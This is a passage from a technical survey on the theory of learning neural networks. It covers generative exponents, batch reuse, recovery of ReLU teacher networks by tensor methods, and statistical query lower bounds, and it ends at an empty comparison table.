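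A generative exponent above 2 requires an unusual coincidence. The target $y = z^2e^{-z^2}$, for example, has exponent 4. Every label between 0 and the maximum comes from two values of $z^2$, one below 1 and one above. Their probabilities balance so that the average of $z^2$ is exactly 1 for every label, leaving no signal of degree 2. Damian and colleagues construct smooth targets with any exponent, but *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes targets with exponents above 2 as extremely fine-tuned. It also finds that heavy label noise can make some targets with exponent 2 much harder to learn than others.

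A spectral algorithm by Damian and colleagues finds the direction from about $n^{\max(1,\,k^*/2)}$ examples, and they prove a matching lower bound for statistical query algorithms. When $k^* > 2$, the spectral algorithm needs more examples than exhaustive search, which would need only order $n$, but it runs in polynomial time.

Transforming the labels does not help with parities. A parity label takes only two values, so any transformation of it is a constant plus a multiple of the original label, which only scales the correlations with products of bits by that multiple.

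### Why reusing a batch helps

Ordinary gradient descent can transform the labels on its own if it sees the same examples twice. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, prove this for Gaussian inputs. When a neuron trains on an example $(x, y)$, the step adds a multiple of $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$ to its weights. On the second visit, the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ has therefore shifted by an amount that depends on $y$. With suitable scaling, the second gradient contains

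$$y\,\sigma'\big(w\cdot x + y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\big)\,x,$$

which is a non-linear function of the label. A fresh example is nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones, so its weighted sum has no such shift.

With a batch of order $n$ examples, two steps are enough for the hidden layer to overlap substantially with every relevant direction that has a linear correlation with some polynomial of the label. This condition holds for many targets with large leaps. The result disproved a conjecture in the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could reduce the number needed only to $n^{\text{leap}/2}$.

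Dandi and colleagues simulated a single ReLU neuron in 5,000 dimensions with 15,000 examples. On the third Hermite polynomial, gradient descent on one repeated batch found the hidden direction in two steps, while gradient descent on fresh batches of the same size made no progress. Both methods failed on the fourth Hermite polynomial, which is even. The theorem predicts this failure for any fixed number of steps, because a label that is the same for $z$ and $-z$ has no linear correlation with $z$, but it does not rule out success when the number of steps grows with $n$. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reuse batches over a growing number of steps to learn every polynomial target, including even ones, from about $n$ examples up to logarithmic factors. This recovers an earlier result by Lee and others.

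### The newest bounds

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues covers every generative exponent $k^*$. It is the first proof that a gradient-based method for a network with one hidden layer can find the direction from about $n^{\max(1,\,k^*/2)}$ examples, which matches the statistical query lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound for such networks was $n^{k^*-1}$ for exponents of 2 or more. With $k^* = 4$ and 1,000 dimensions, the new bound is about a million examples, and the old one is about a billion.

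The improvement comes from averaging over many slightly different neurons. At a random start, the gradient on one example has a component of size $n^{-(k^*-1)/2}$ in the hidden direction and a total length of about $\sqrt n$. Averaging over $m$ examples shrinks the noise to $\sqrt{n/m}$, so $m$ must exceed $n^{k^*-1}$ before the average points closer to the hidden direction than a random vector does. Chen and colleagues add random perturbations to each neuron's weights and average the gradients of the perturbed copies. The copies share the same signal, but much of their noise is independent and cancels.

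This requires an activation with no low-degree components, because those would bring back correlated noise. The general construction uses the Hermite polynomial of degree $k^*$ as the activation and a specially designed random loss function, so the exponent must be known in advance. The network has only about $\log n$ neurons, but each needs about $n^{(k^*+1)/2}$ perturbed copies, or 30 million in the example above. In simulations with $z^2e^{-z^2}$, the number of examples needed grew roughly like $n^2$, as the theorem predicts.

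If the hidden direction has only $s$ non-zero entries, with $s$ well below $\sqrt n$, a modified perturbation reduces the number of examples needed to about $s^{k^*}$. For ten non-zero entries and $k^* = 4$, this is about 10,000 examples, and the number depends on the input length only through logarithmic factors.

The generative leap extends the generative exponent to targets with several directions. A learner finds some directions first and uses them to find the next ones, and the hardest stage determines the exponent. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reports a lower bound and a matching spectral algorithm with $n^{k^*/2}$ examples, where $k^*$ is now the generative leap. Its theorem on neural networks assumes a generative leap of 2 and a single transformation of the label that reveals all the directions at once. *Optimal scaling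 laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) shows that when the generative exponent is 2, networks with one hidden layer can also learn targets whose directions differ in importance, at the best possible rates.

### Standard and altered training

Most of the proofs are for a modified training algorithm. The table lists the main changes and the number of examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

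| Source | Target | Changes to ordinary training | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues | One direction, information exponent $k \ge 3$ | One neuron with the target's activation, rescaled at every step | $n^{k-1}$ |
| Abbe and colleagues, 2022 | Staircases on bits | One layer at a time, special activation in the general case | $n$ |
| Abbe and colleagues, 2023 | Nested Hermite products with leap at least 2 | One layer at a time, hidden weights capped and rescaled | $n^{\text{leap}-1}$ |
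| Barak and colleagues | Parity of $k$ uniform bits | Special initial weights, very large batches | $n^k$ per step |
| Daniely and Malach | Parity with biased inputs | Population loss, special initial weights | Not counted |
| Dandi and colleagues | Several directions, no symmetry | Output weights fixed, one batch reused | $n$ |
| Chen and colleagues | One direction, generative exponent $k^*$ | Perturbed copies, special loss and activation, rescaling | $n^{\max(1,\,k^*/2)}$ |

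Some of these changes mainly make the proofs easier. Ordinary training, with both layers updated together from standard random weights, can also learn staircases and small parities. The perturbed copies have a larger effect, since Chen and colleagues estimate that plain stochastic gradient descent needs at least $n^{k^*-1}$ fresh examples when $k^*$ is above 2. The results of Ben Arous, Dandi and Chen also concern only the hidden directions, so predicting the label requires a further step that fits the output layer.

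## Recovering a fully connected teacher network from Gaussian inputs

Finding the space that the relevant directions span does not determine the individual neurons of a network. Let the target be a fully connected teacher with $k$ hidden neurons,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x),$$

where the weight vectors $w_i$ have length 1 and the inputs are $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. Most algorithms that provably learn such a teacher are not gradient methods. They average the label times polynomials in the input, then solve for the weights with linear algebra.

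### Solving for the weights of two neurons

The polynomials come from Hermite tensors, which extend the Hermite polynomials to several variables. The tensor of order $j$ is a $j$-way table of degree-$j$ polynomials. At order 1 it is $x$ itself, and at order 2 it is the matrix $xx^\top - I$. Multiplying by the label $y$ and averaging gives

$$\mathbb E[yx]=\tfrac12\sum_i a_iw_i,\qquad \mathbb E[y(xx^\top-I)]=c\sum_i a_iw_iw_i^\top,\qquad \mathbb E[y\,\mathrm{He}_4(x)]=-c\sum_i a_iw_i^{\otimes 4},$$

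with $c = 1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.4$. The entries of the four-way table $w^{\otimes4}$ are the products of four coordinates of $w$. The order-3 average is zero, because a ReLU is a linear function plus an even one.

Take two neurons with output weights of 1 and weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Dividing the order-2 average by $c$ gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

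This matrix alone does not determine the weights. A teacher with two perpendicular weight vectors and output weights of 1.6 and 0.4 can have the same matrix. The order-4 average distinguishes the two teachers. Multiplying it by a vector $u$ along two of its four directions and dividing by $-c$ leaves

$$B=\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot u)^2\,w_iw_i^\top.$$

For $u=(1,1)$ the factors $(w_i\cdot u)^2$ are 1 and 1.96, and

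$$BA^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.72\\0&1.96\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, the teacher's weight vectors. Almost any $u$ works, since it only has to make the factors different. The output weights cancel out of $BA^{-1}$, so the method also works when they are unequal or negative. Their values can then be found from the equation for $A$.

Each vector's sign is still unknown, because $w$ and $-w$ have the same even powers. The order-1 average determines the signs if the weight vectors are linearly independent. Otherwise, the signs may be impossible to determine. For example, three vectors of equal length in a plane at 120° to one another add up to zero, so with equal output weights, reversing all three leaves the teacher's function unchanged.

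### Nearly dependent and cancelling neurons

Inverting $A$, as the calculation requires, becomes unstable when the weight vectors are nearly linearly dependent. For two vectors at an angle $\theta$ with output weights of 1, the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ is $1-\cos\theta$. At 1° this is 0.00015, so the inversion can magnify sampling errors about 6,600 times. Because sampling errors shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, compensating could take 43 million times as many examples as for perpendicular vectors.

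Near-dependence makes the weights hard to recover, but prediction is also less sensitive to getting them right. A single neuron halfway between the two vectors, with an output weight of 2, has a mean squared error of about $3\times10^{-7}$, while the labels have a mean square of about 2.

Cancellation is a more serious problem for prediction. The function

$$|x_1|+|x_2|-\frac{|x_1+x_2|}{\sqrt2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2}$$

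is a network of eight ReLU neurons, two for each absolute value. Its averages of order 0 to 3 are all zero, so the first trace of it appears at order 4. Using ten evenly spaced lines with alternating signs instead of four, a network of 20 neurons has no non-zero average below order 10. In 1,000 dimensions, the order-10 tensor has $10^{30}$ entries.

The polynomial-time recovery theorems exclude both problems by assuming that the weight vectors, or suitable tensor powers of them, are linearly independent. Their bounds get worse as the smallest singular value of the weight matrix approaches zero.

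### Tensor decomposition, with or without gradient descent

In *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015) do not use gradient descent. The inputs need not be Gaussian, but the learner must know their density, as an experimenter who chooses the inputs would. The third derivatives of this density, divided by the density, replace the order-3 Hermite tensor. By the chain rule, the resulting average is again a weighted sum of $w_i^{\otimes3}$. A tensor decomposition recovers the weight vectors, a Fourier method finds the biases, and linear regression fits the output layer.

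The theorem covers sigmoid-like activations whose average third derivative is not zero. For Gaussian inputs, the number of examples is of order

$$\frac{k\,n^3}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{s_{\max}^2}{s_{\min}^6},$$

where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values of the weight matrix. With ten neurons, 100 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $10^9$ if all the singular values are 1. Lowering only the smallest to 0.1 raises it to $10^{15}$. Janzamin and colleagues also bound the error for smooth targets that are not networks, provided a network of the chosen size approximates them well.

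Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017) prove in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* that gradient descent can recover a fully connected teacher with at most $n$ neurons, starting from rough estimates found by a tensor method. The approach is the same as in their work on convolutional teachers and has the same weakness, which is that the bounds can grow exponentially with $k$.

To reduce the number of examples needed, the tensor method uses a low-order average to find the $k$-dimensional space that contains the weight vectors, and decomposes a three-way tensor only within that space. For five neurons in 1,000 dimensions, this tensor has 125 entries instead of a billion. The number of examples needed then grows only linearly with the input dimension $n$. Gradient descent refines the tensor method's rough estimates, so the number of examples also grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

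The full guarantee requires a smooth activation, such as the squared ReLU. *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (2018) extends the combination to the ordinary ReLU and to noisy labels, where the weights converge up to a statistical error.

The starting point also affected convergence in an experiment by Zhong and colleagues with five squared-ReLU neurons, ten dimensions and 10,000 examples. Gradient descent converged fastest from the tensor estimates. It also converged from random hidden weights if the output weights were already correct. When both layers started from random weights and were trained together, it did not converge even with more iterations.

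### Neurons with biases

A bias changes how much a neuron contributes to each average. Awasthi and colleagues show that a ReLU neuron with bias $b$ contributes

$$(-1)^j\,a\,\mathrm{He}_{j-2}(b)\,\frac{e^{-b^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;w^{\otimes j}$$

to the average of order $j\ge2$. Here $\mathrm{He}_0=1$, $\mathrm{He}_1=b$ and $\mathrm{He}_2=b^2-1$ are Hermite polynomials without the earlier scaling. A neuron with a bias of 1 or $-1$ is therefore missing from the order-4 average, and one with no bias is missing from order 3.

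Every neuron appears in at least one of the two tensors, because consecutive Hermite polynomials are never zero at the same point. The algorithm decomposes both tensors, merges the resulting lists of weight vectors, and removes duplicates. It then recovers each neuron's bias $b$ from the ratio of its order-3 coefficient to its order-2 coefficient, which equals $-b$.

Neurons with biases of very large magnitude cannot be recovered this way. At $b=5$, the exponential factor is below $4\times10^{-6}$, so the neuron can't be distinguished from sampling noise. But a neuron with $b=5$ is effectively linear, and one with $b=-5$ almost always outputs zero. The algorithm therefore fits a single linear function to all these neurons together, which adds at most two neurons to the network it returns.

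This is not a gradient method, and it runs in polynomial time as long as the weight vectors are not close to linearly dependent. By using higher-order averages, it can also learn more neurons than there are input dimensions, because the tensor powers of the weight vectors can be linearly independent even when the vectors themselves are not. In 100 dimensions, averages up to order 6 are enough for almost 5,000 neurons if the teacher's weights are randomly perturbed by a small amount. The signs may remain ambiguous in this case, but the returned network still predicts well.

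### Spurious minima and a redesigned loss

Ordinary training uses the same averages implicitly. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, show this for a student with weight vectors $v_i$ of length 1 and output weights $c_i$. Its squared loss on the population is, up to a constant for label noise,

$$\sum_{j\ge0}\hat\sigma_j^2\,\Big\|\sum_i a_iw_i^{\otimes j}-\sum_i c_iv_i^{\otimes j}\Big\|^2,$$

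where $\hat\sigma_j$ is the activation's coefficient on the normalized Hermite polynomial of degree $j$. Gradient descent on this loss tries to decompose tensors of every order at the same time.

In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent did not reach the teacher, even with perpendicular weight vectors, no label noise and fresh examples at every step. They conclude that the loss has spurious local minima. In practice, the problem went away when they kept only the terms of order 2 and 4, but they could not prove that it always would.

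Their theorem uses a different loss. For perpendicular teacher vectors and positive output weights it is, up to constants,

$$\sum_i a_i\sum_{j\ne l}(w_i\cdot v_j)^2(w_i\cdot v_l)^2\;-\;\mu\sum_{i,j}a_i\,(w_i\cdot v_j)^4\;+\;\lambda\sum_j\big(\|v_j\|^2-1\big)^2.$$

The first term penalizes two student neurons for overlapping with the same teacher neuron. For a two-neuron teacher, it is $2a_1$ if both student vectors equal $w_1$ and zero if each student matches a different teacher neuron. The second term pulls each student vector towards a single teacher vector, and the third keeps its length near 1. The learner can compute the first two terms without knowing the $w_i$ by averaging the label times degree-4 polynomials.

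Every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum and gives the teacher's weight vectors up to order, sign and a small change in length. The second term is essential, because without it spurious minima appear when the largest output weight is more than twice the smallest. At every saddle point, the loss curves clearly downward in some direction. Stochastic gradient descent therefore learns the weight vectors in polynomial time, and a separate regression recovers the output weights. The approach extends to any linearly independent weight vectors. It uses gradient methods throughout, but practitioners do not use this loss.

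*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that bad minima can occur with the ordinary squared loss on a finite training set. The teacher is $\tfrac12x_1^4+\tfrac12x_3^4$, and the student has the same architecture. One example has a strict local minimum that is not global, and another has a saddle point where the loss decreases only at fourth order. The examples are constructed, so they do not show how often training gets stuck.

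Extra neurons seem to help. Ge and colleagues report that wider students had less trouble in practice, and a short calculation suggests why. Let $r(x)$ be the teacher's output minus the student's at a spurious minimum. Rescaling a student neuron cannot lower the loss there, so $r$ is uncorrelated with each student neuron's output. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[r^2]=\sum_i a_i\,\mathbb E\big[r(x)\max(0,w_i\cdot x)\big].$$

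The left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is too. A new neuron pointing along that $w_i$, with a small output weight of the same sign as $a_i$, would lower the loss. So a student with a spare neuron of zero weight is no longer at a local minimum. This does not prove that training succeeds, because the spare neuron might duplicate an existing one and leave the student stuck. Extra neurons also make the weights ambiguous, since a wider student can compute the teacher's function with many different weights.

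### Learning without a condition on the weights

If the goal is prediction rather than recovery, the weight vectors can be arbitrary, but until 2026 the known algorithms were not polynomial in all the relevant quantities. None of them is a gradient method.

The problem is easier with positive output weights, because the neurons cannot cancel each other out. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* uses the order-2 average to find a low-dimensional space sufficient for prediction, then searches through candidate networks in that space. This takes time polynomial in $n$ when $k$ is at most about $\sqrt{\log n}$. *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2020) narrows the search with higher-order averages.

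For output weights of either sign, *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gives the first algorithm that is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ for every fixed $k$. *A Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Learning Shallow Networks* (2023) replaces that algorithm's several stages with one and reduces the exponent in the running time to order $k^2$. Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, reduce it further to order $k$, which is close to the best possible for algorithms that use only correlations with the label. Unlike the single-stage algorithm, theirs does not return a ReLU network.

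In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first algorithm for positive output weights whose running time is polynomial in $n$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$ together (*Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*). The table compares running times for teachers without biases.

| Source | Output weights | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds* | Positive | $\mathrm{poly}(n/\varepsilon)+(k/\varepsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ |
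| *Small Covers* | Positive | $\mathrm{poly}(nk/\varepsilon)+(k/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2k)}$ |
| *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* | Any sign | $(n/\varepsilon)^{\mathrm{quasipoly}(k)}$ |
| *A Faster and Simpler Algorithm* | Any sign | $(nk/\varepsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | Any sign | $(nk/\varepsilon)^{O(k)}$ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Positive | $\mathrm{poly}(n,k,1/\varepsilon)$ |

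With five neurons, 1,000 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $(nk/\varepsilon)^k$ is already about $3\times10^{23}$. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe two other algorithms. One, by Chen, Klivans and Meka, learns bias-free ReLU networks of any depth in time polynomial in $n$ but exponential in the network's size and in $1/\varepsilon$. A later one, by Diakonikolas and Kane, learns networks with positive output weights in time polynomial in $n$ and $k$ but exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

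### How the polynomial-time algorithm works

The new algorithm first subtracts the linear part of the target, which the order-1 average gives. What remains is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i a_i\,|w_i\cdot x|,$$

so the signs of the weight vectors no longer matter. It then takes an average of high order $2p+2$ and multiplies it by a random vector $u$ in all but two directions, which gives a multiple of

$$\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot u)^{2p}\,w_iw_i^\top.$$

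This is the matrix $B$ from the two-neuron example with a higher power. If $u$ overlaps twice as much with $w_1$ as with any other weight vector, then at $p=10$ the factor for $w_1$ is at least a million times larger than the others. If the output weights are comparable, the top eigenvector therefore points almost exactly along $w_1$. Weight vectors close to $w_1$ reinforce that direction, so near-dependence does no harm. Repeating this with many random vectors gives a list containing a rough estimate of every important weight vector, along with many useless entries.

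High powers also shrink the signal: for 100 neurons, a typical overlap is about 0.1, and its 20th power is $10^{-20}$. Estimating such small numbers directly would take more than polynomially many examples. The algorithm avoids this by using complex random vectors, for which much of the error cancels. For a real Gaussian vector in 1,000 dimensions, $u^\top u$ is about 1,000. For a complex one with independent Gaussian real and imaginary parts, the squares of the two parts largely cancel, and $u^\top u$ typically has magnitude about 90. The algorithm also never writes out the high-order tensors in full.

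The remaining steps refine the list. To improve an estimate $v$, the algorithm keeps mainly examples with small $v\cdot x$. On these examples the teacher looks like another sum of ReLUs, whose weight vectors point from $v$ towards the true ones. Rough estimates of these directions are enough to shrink the angle to each true vector by a constant factor. The algorithm then discards estimates that are far from every true weight vector and merges those that are close together, leaving at most $k$ estimates. After about $\log(k/\varepsilon)$ rounds, a convex regression fits the output weights.

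The updates resemble gradient steps, but their directions come from eigenvectors rather than the gradient of a training loss. The result guarantees learning but not recovery, because one estimate may represent several nearby neurons. The concurrent paper *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) proves a similar theorem and extends it to arbitrary labels. For arbitrary labels, the squared error is at most the unavoidable noise, plus about $k^3$ times the error of the best positive network (up to logarithmic factors), plus $\varepsilon$.

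No one yet knows whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for networks with mixed-sign output weights and no biases. Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm can work using only correlations with the label, and no algorithm limited to such correlations can handle mixed signs in polynomial time.

### When the learner chooses the inputs

The learner can handle mixed signs if it can query the teacher's output at any input. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this setting that also allows biases. Queries help because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope along a straight line through the input space changes where a neuron switches on or off. Comparing the gradients on the two sides of such a point reveals that neuron's weights, even if its contribution to every low-order average cancels.

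Tang and colleagues (October 2026) use queries to recover deep networks. Their teacher has $L$ layers of weights and the activation $t^p$, where $p$ is even and at least 4. All weights after the first layer are non-negative, so the output is convex in the input, although the training loss is still not convex in the weights. The teacher has no biases, and each layer is narrower than the one before. The weight matrices must also be well conditioned, and certain eigenvalues must be clearly separated.

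The method recovers one layer at a time. For the first layer, write the teacher as $f(x)=h(W^\top x)$ and suppose for simplicity that $W$ is square. The learner samples inputs uniformly from the region where $f(x)\le1$. Convexity makes this possible in polynomial time. Because $p$ is even, flipping the sign of any coordinate of $W^\top x$ changes neither $h$ nor the region, so different coordinates are uncorrelated. The same holds for the coordinates of the gradient of $h$. It follows that

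$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top\big]\;\mathbb E\big[xx^\top\big]=W\Theta W^{-1}$$

for some diagonal matrix $\Theta$. As in the two-neuron example, the eigenvectors are the weight vectors, here the columns of $W$. Once the learner knows the first layer, it can work out which inputs produce a desired input to the second layer, and then recover that layer in the same way. The last hidden layer needs a separate calculation from second derivatives.

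The gradients here are with respect to the input, and the learner estimates them from queries. The algorithm does not run gradient descent on the weights. For fixed $p$ and $L$, and with the conditioning constants held fixed, the number of queries is at most about

$$nr+r^{L^2+O(L)}\,\delta^{-2e},$$

where $r$ is the width of the first hidden layer, $\delta$ is the desired accuracy of the weights and $e\approx2.72$.

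With $p=4$ and $L=5$, the teacher is a polynomial of degree 256. Tang and colleagues show that the neural tangent kernel needs nearly $n^{256}$ random examples to learn this class, while the leading part of their algorithm's exponent is $L^2=25$. Their algorithm both abandons the fixed kernel and chooses its own inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either change. Recovering just the first layer still takes about $r^{13}/\delta^2$ queries, or $10^{15}$ for ten neurons and an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

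## Where gradients carry too little information

No algorithm that uses the labels only through correlations can learn every mixed-sign ReLU network in polynomial time. Gradient descent on the population squared loss is such an algorithm, so the limit applies to it. The proofs do not rely on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP. They hold for any network being trained, so adding width or depth does not remove the limit.

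### Gradients as statistical queries

A statistical query algorithm learns from approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function $\phi(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ and receives a number within a tolerance $\tau$ of the average $\mathbb E[\phi(x,y)]$. Its efficiency depends on how many queries it makes and how accurate the answers must be. In a correlational statistical query, $\phi(x,y)=g(x)\,y$, so the answer is an approximate correlation between the label and a function of the input.

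The gradient of the squared loss for a student network $h_w$ is

$$\nabla_w\,\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(h_w(x)-y)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[h_w(x)\nabla_w h_w(x)\big]-\mathbb E\big[y\,\nabla_w h_w(x)\big].$$

The average of $h_w\nabla_w h_w$ does not involve the labels, so a learner who knows the input distribution can compute it without queries. The average of $y\,\nabla_w h_w$ takes one correlational query per weight. Noise or rounding errors of size $\tau$ hide differences between targets that are smaller than $\tau$, as the tolerance does. The tensor methods that recover teacher networks also use correlational queries, since they average products of the label and polynomials in the input.

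With real data, the tolerance $\tau$ has to cover the sampling error. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard estimate that answering a query with failure probability $\delta$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\tau^2$ examples. For a tolerance of 0.001 and a 1% chance of failure, a query needs about ten million examples.

### Why each query excludes few targets

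Let $f_1,\dots,f_N$ be the possible targets, each with a mean square of 1 and uncorrelated with the others. For any query function $g$ with a mean square of at most 1, Bessel's inequality gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[g(x)f_i(x)\big]^2\le 1.$$

At most $1/\tau^2$ targets can therefore have a correlation with $g$ larger than $\tau$ in magnitude. For all the others, 0 is a valid answer to the query. If every answer is 0, at least two targets are consistent with all the answers after fewer than $(N-1)\tau^2$ queries. The mean squared difference between two such targets is 2, so any prediction has a squared error of at least ½ on one of them.

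The targets only need to be nearly uncorrelated. When no two targets have a correlation above $\gamma$, each query excludes fewer than $1/(\tau^2-\gamma)$ of them, provided $\tau^2>\gamma$. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar statement in terms of average correlations, following work by Szörényi.

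Parities are the standard example. There are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, parities on 100 uniformly random bits, and any two are uncorrelated. A statistical query with tolerance 0.001 excludes at most a million of them, so learning an unknown parity takes at least $10^{24}$ queries.

Other statistical queries do not help with parities. Because the label takes only two values, every query is the sum of a part that does not depend on the label and a correlational query.

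Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, use the count to prove a limit on training. They consider gradient descent on the population loss of any polynomial-size network, starting from any initial weights, with Gaussian noise added to each step. The target is a parity chosen at random from all $2^n$. For large enough $n$, the accuracy stays below $\tfrac12+2^{-n/10}$ during the first $2^{n/10}$ steps, even if the noise variance is as small as $2^{-n/10}$ and the step size and largest allowed derivative are as large as $2^{n/10}$.

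For parities of $k$ out of $n$ bits, noisy gradient descent with polynomial resources can learn a random target only if $k$ stays bounded as $n$ grows. Abbe and Sandon derive this from the average squared correlation between two random targets, which is $1/\binom nk$. By the permutation argument, if the initial weights are symmetric, noisy gradient descent also fails on a single fixed parity when $k$ is unbounded.

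The problem is easy for an algorithm that reads examples one at a time. With $-1$ written as 1 and $+1$ as 0, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in $n$ unknowns, which record whether each bit belongs to the parity. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the answer with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about a million operations. If noise as small as Abbe and Sandon require were added to the labels, rounding would remove it and the method would still work. Gradient descent fails because it averages over examples before using them.

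Parities therefore show that a statistical query lower bound need not apply to all algorithms. For other problems, these bounds nearly match the best known algorithms. Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, study how to compete with the best linear threshold function when the labels are arbitrary and the inputs are slightly perturbed. For perturbations of size $\sigma$ and excess error $\varepsilon\le\sigma$, they prove a lower bound of $n^{\Omega(1/\sigma^2+\log(1/\varepsilon))}$. The best known method takes about $n^{(1/\sigma^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent.

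### Networks that behave like parities

Goel and colleagues carry the parity argument over to Gaussian inputs and ordinary fully connected networks. They choose a set $S$ of $k$ of the $n$ inputs, use all $2^k$ sign patterns as hidden weight vectors, and give each neuron the parity of its pattern as its output weight:

$$f_S(x)=\sum_{w\in\{-1,1\}^k}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^k w_i\Big)\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{w\cdot x_S}{\sqrt k}\Big).$$

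Half of the output weights are $+1$ and half are $-1$. For $k=2$ and ReLU neurons, this is

$$\frac{|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\;\mathrm{sign}(x_1x_2)\,\min(|x_1|,|x_2|).$$

The sign of the output is the parity of the signs of the two inputs. The same happens for larger $k$, because reversing the sign of one input in $S$ reverses the output. (With ReLU neurons $k$ has to be even, since for odd $k$ above 1 the terms cancel completely.)

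Two different sets give uncorrelated networks. If an input belongs to $S$ but not to $T$, reversing its sign turns $f_Sf_T$ into $-f_Sf_T$ but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the average of the product is zero. The same proof works for any distribution with this symmetry.

With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}000$ inputs, there are $2.6\times10^{23}$ such networks, each with 1,024 hidden neurons. If their outputs have a mean square of 1, a learner restricted to correlational queries with tolerance 0.001 needs at least $2.6\times10^{17}$ queries. By the theorem, a learner for general width $q=2^k$ needs either $n^{\Omega(\log q)}$ queries or a tolerance below $n^{-\Omega(\log q)}$. When $q$ is a fixed positive power of $n$, this query count is superpolynomial in $n$, and the tolerance shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial.

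The result would be worthless if the networks' outputs were so small that always predicting 0 was nearly perfect. Goel and colleagues rule this out for Gaussian inputs by proving that the root-mean-square output shrinks at most exponentially in $k$, and therefore at most polynomially in $q$.

One experiment used 14 inputs and a target with 128 tanh neurons. Gradient descent trained a student with 640 neurons to almost zero training error on 6,000 examples, but the student's test error stayed high. The examples contained enough information to identify the target, and a program could do so by testing the candidate network for each of the 3,432 possible sets of seven inputs against the data.

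### Small networks hidden in a plane

*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* proves a stronger bound with far fewer neurons. Its hard targets are networks with alternating output weights and weight vectors evenly spaced in an unknown plane of the $n$-dimensional input space. With $2k$ neurons, every average below order $k$ is zero, as in the eight-neuron network, whose averages vanish below order 4.

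Let $c$ be the largest cosine between a vector in one plane and a vector in another. A Hermite component of order $j$ contributes at most $c^j$ times its share of the variance to the correlation between the two hidden networks. Every component has order at least $k$, so the correlation is at most $c^k$.

Random planes in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with $c$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, and exponentially many planes can all be nearly perpendicular to one another. For 20 neurons in 1,000 dimensions, $c=1/\sqrt n$ gives a correlation of at most $10^{-15}$. A learner then needs either exponentially many queries or answers accurate to about $3\times10^{-8}$, which require around $10^{15}$ examples. In general, learning to within a small constant error requires either $2^{n^{\Omega(1)}}$ correlational queries or a tolerance of $n^{-\Omega(q)}$ for $q$ neurons.

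This cancellation requires output weights of both signs. If all output weights are positive, a neuron with output weight $a$ and a weight vector of length 1 raises the order-2 average along that vector by about $0.4a$, and no other neuron can lower it. A polynomial number of examples is therefore enough to identify the directions that matter. With alternating signs, the order-2 average is zero in every direction, and the learner has to measure averages of much higher order.

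The $2k$ weight vectors of the hard networks are also linearly dependent, since they all lie in one plane. Requiring linear independence is therefore another way to avoid the bound, and it allows output weights with mixed signs. The table compares the lower bound with the algorithms for recovering and predicting teacher networks without biases. For positive output weights, it gives the complexity of the algorithm that Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues published in October 2026, since earlier algorithms were not polynomial in all three quantities. All of these algorithms can work with correlational queries.

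| Output weights | Hidden weight vectors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
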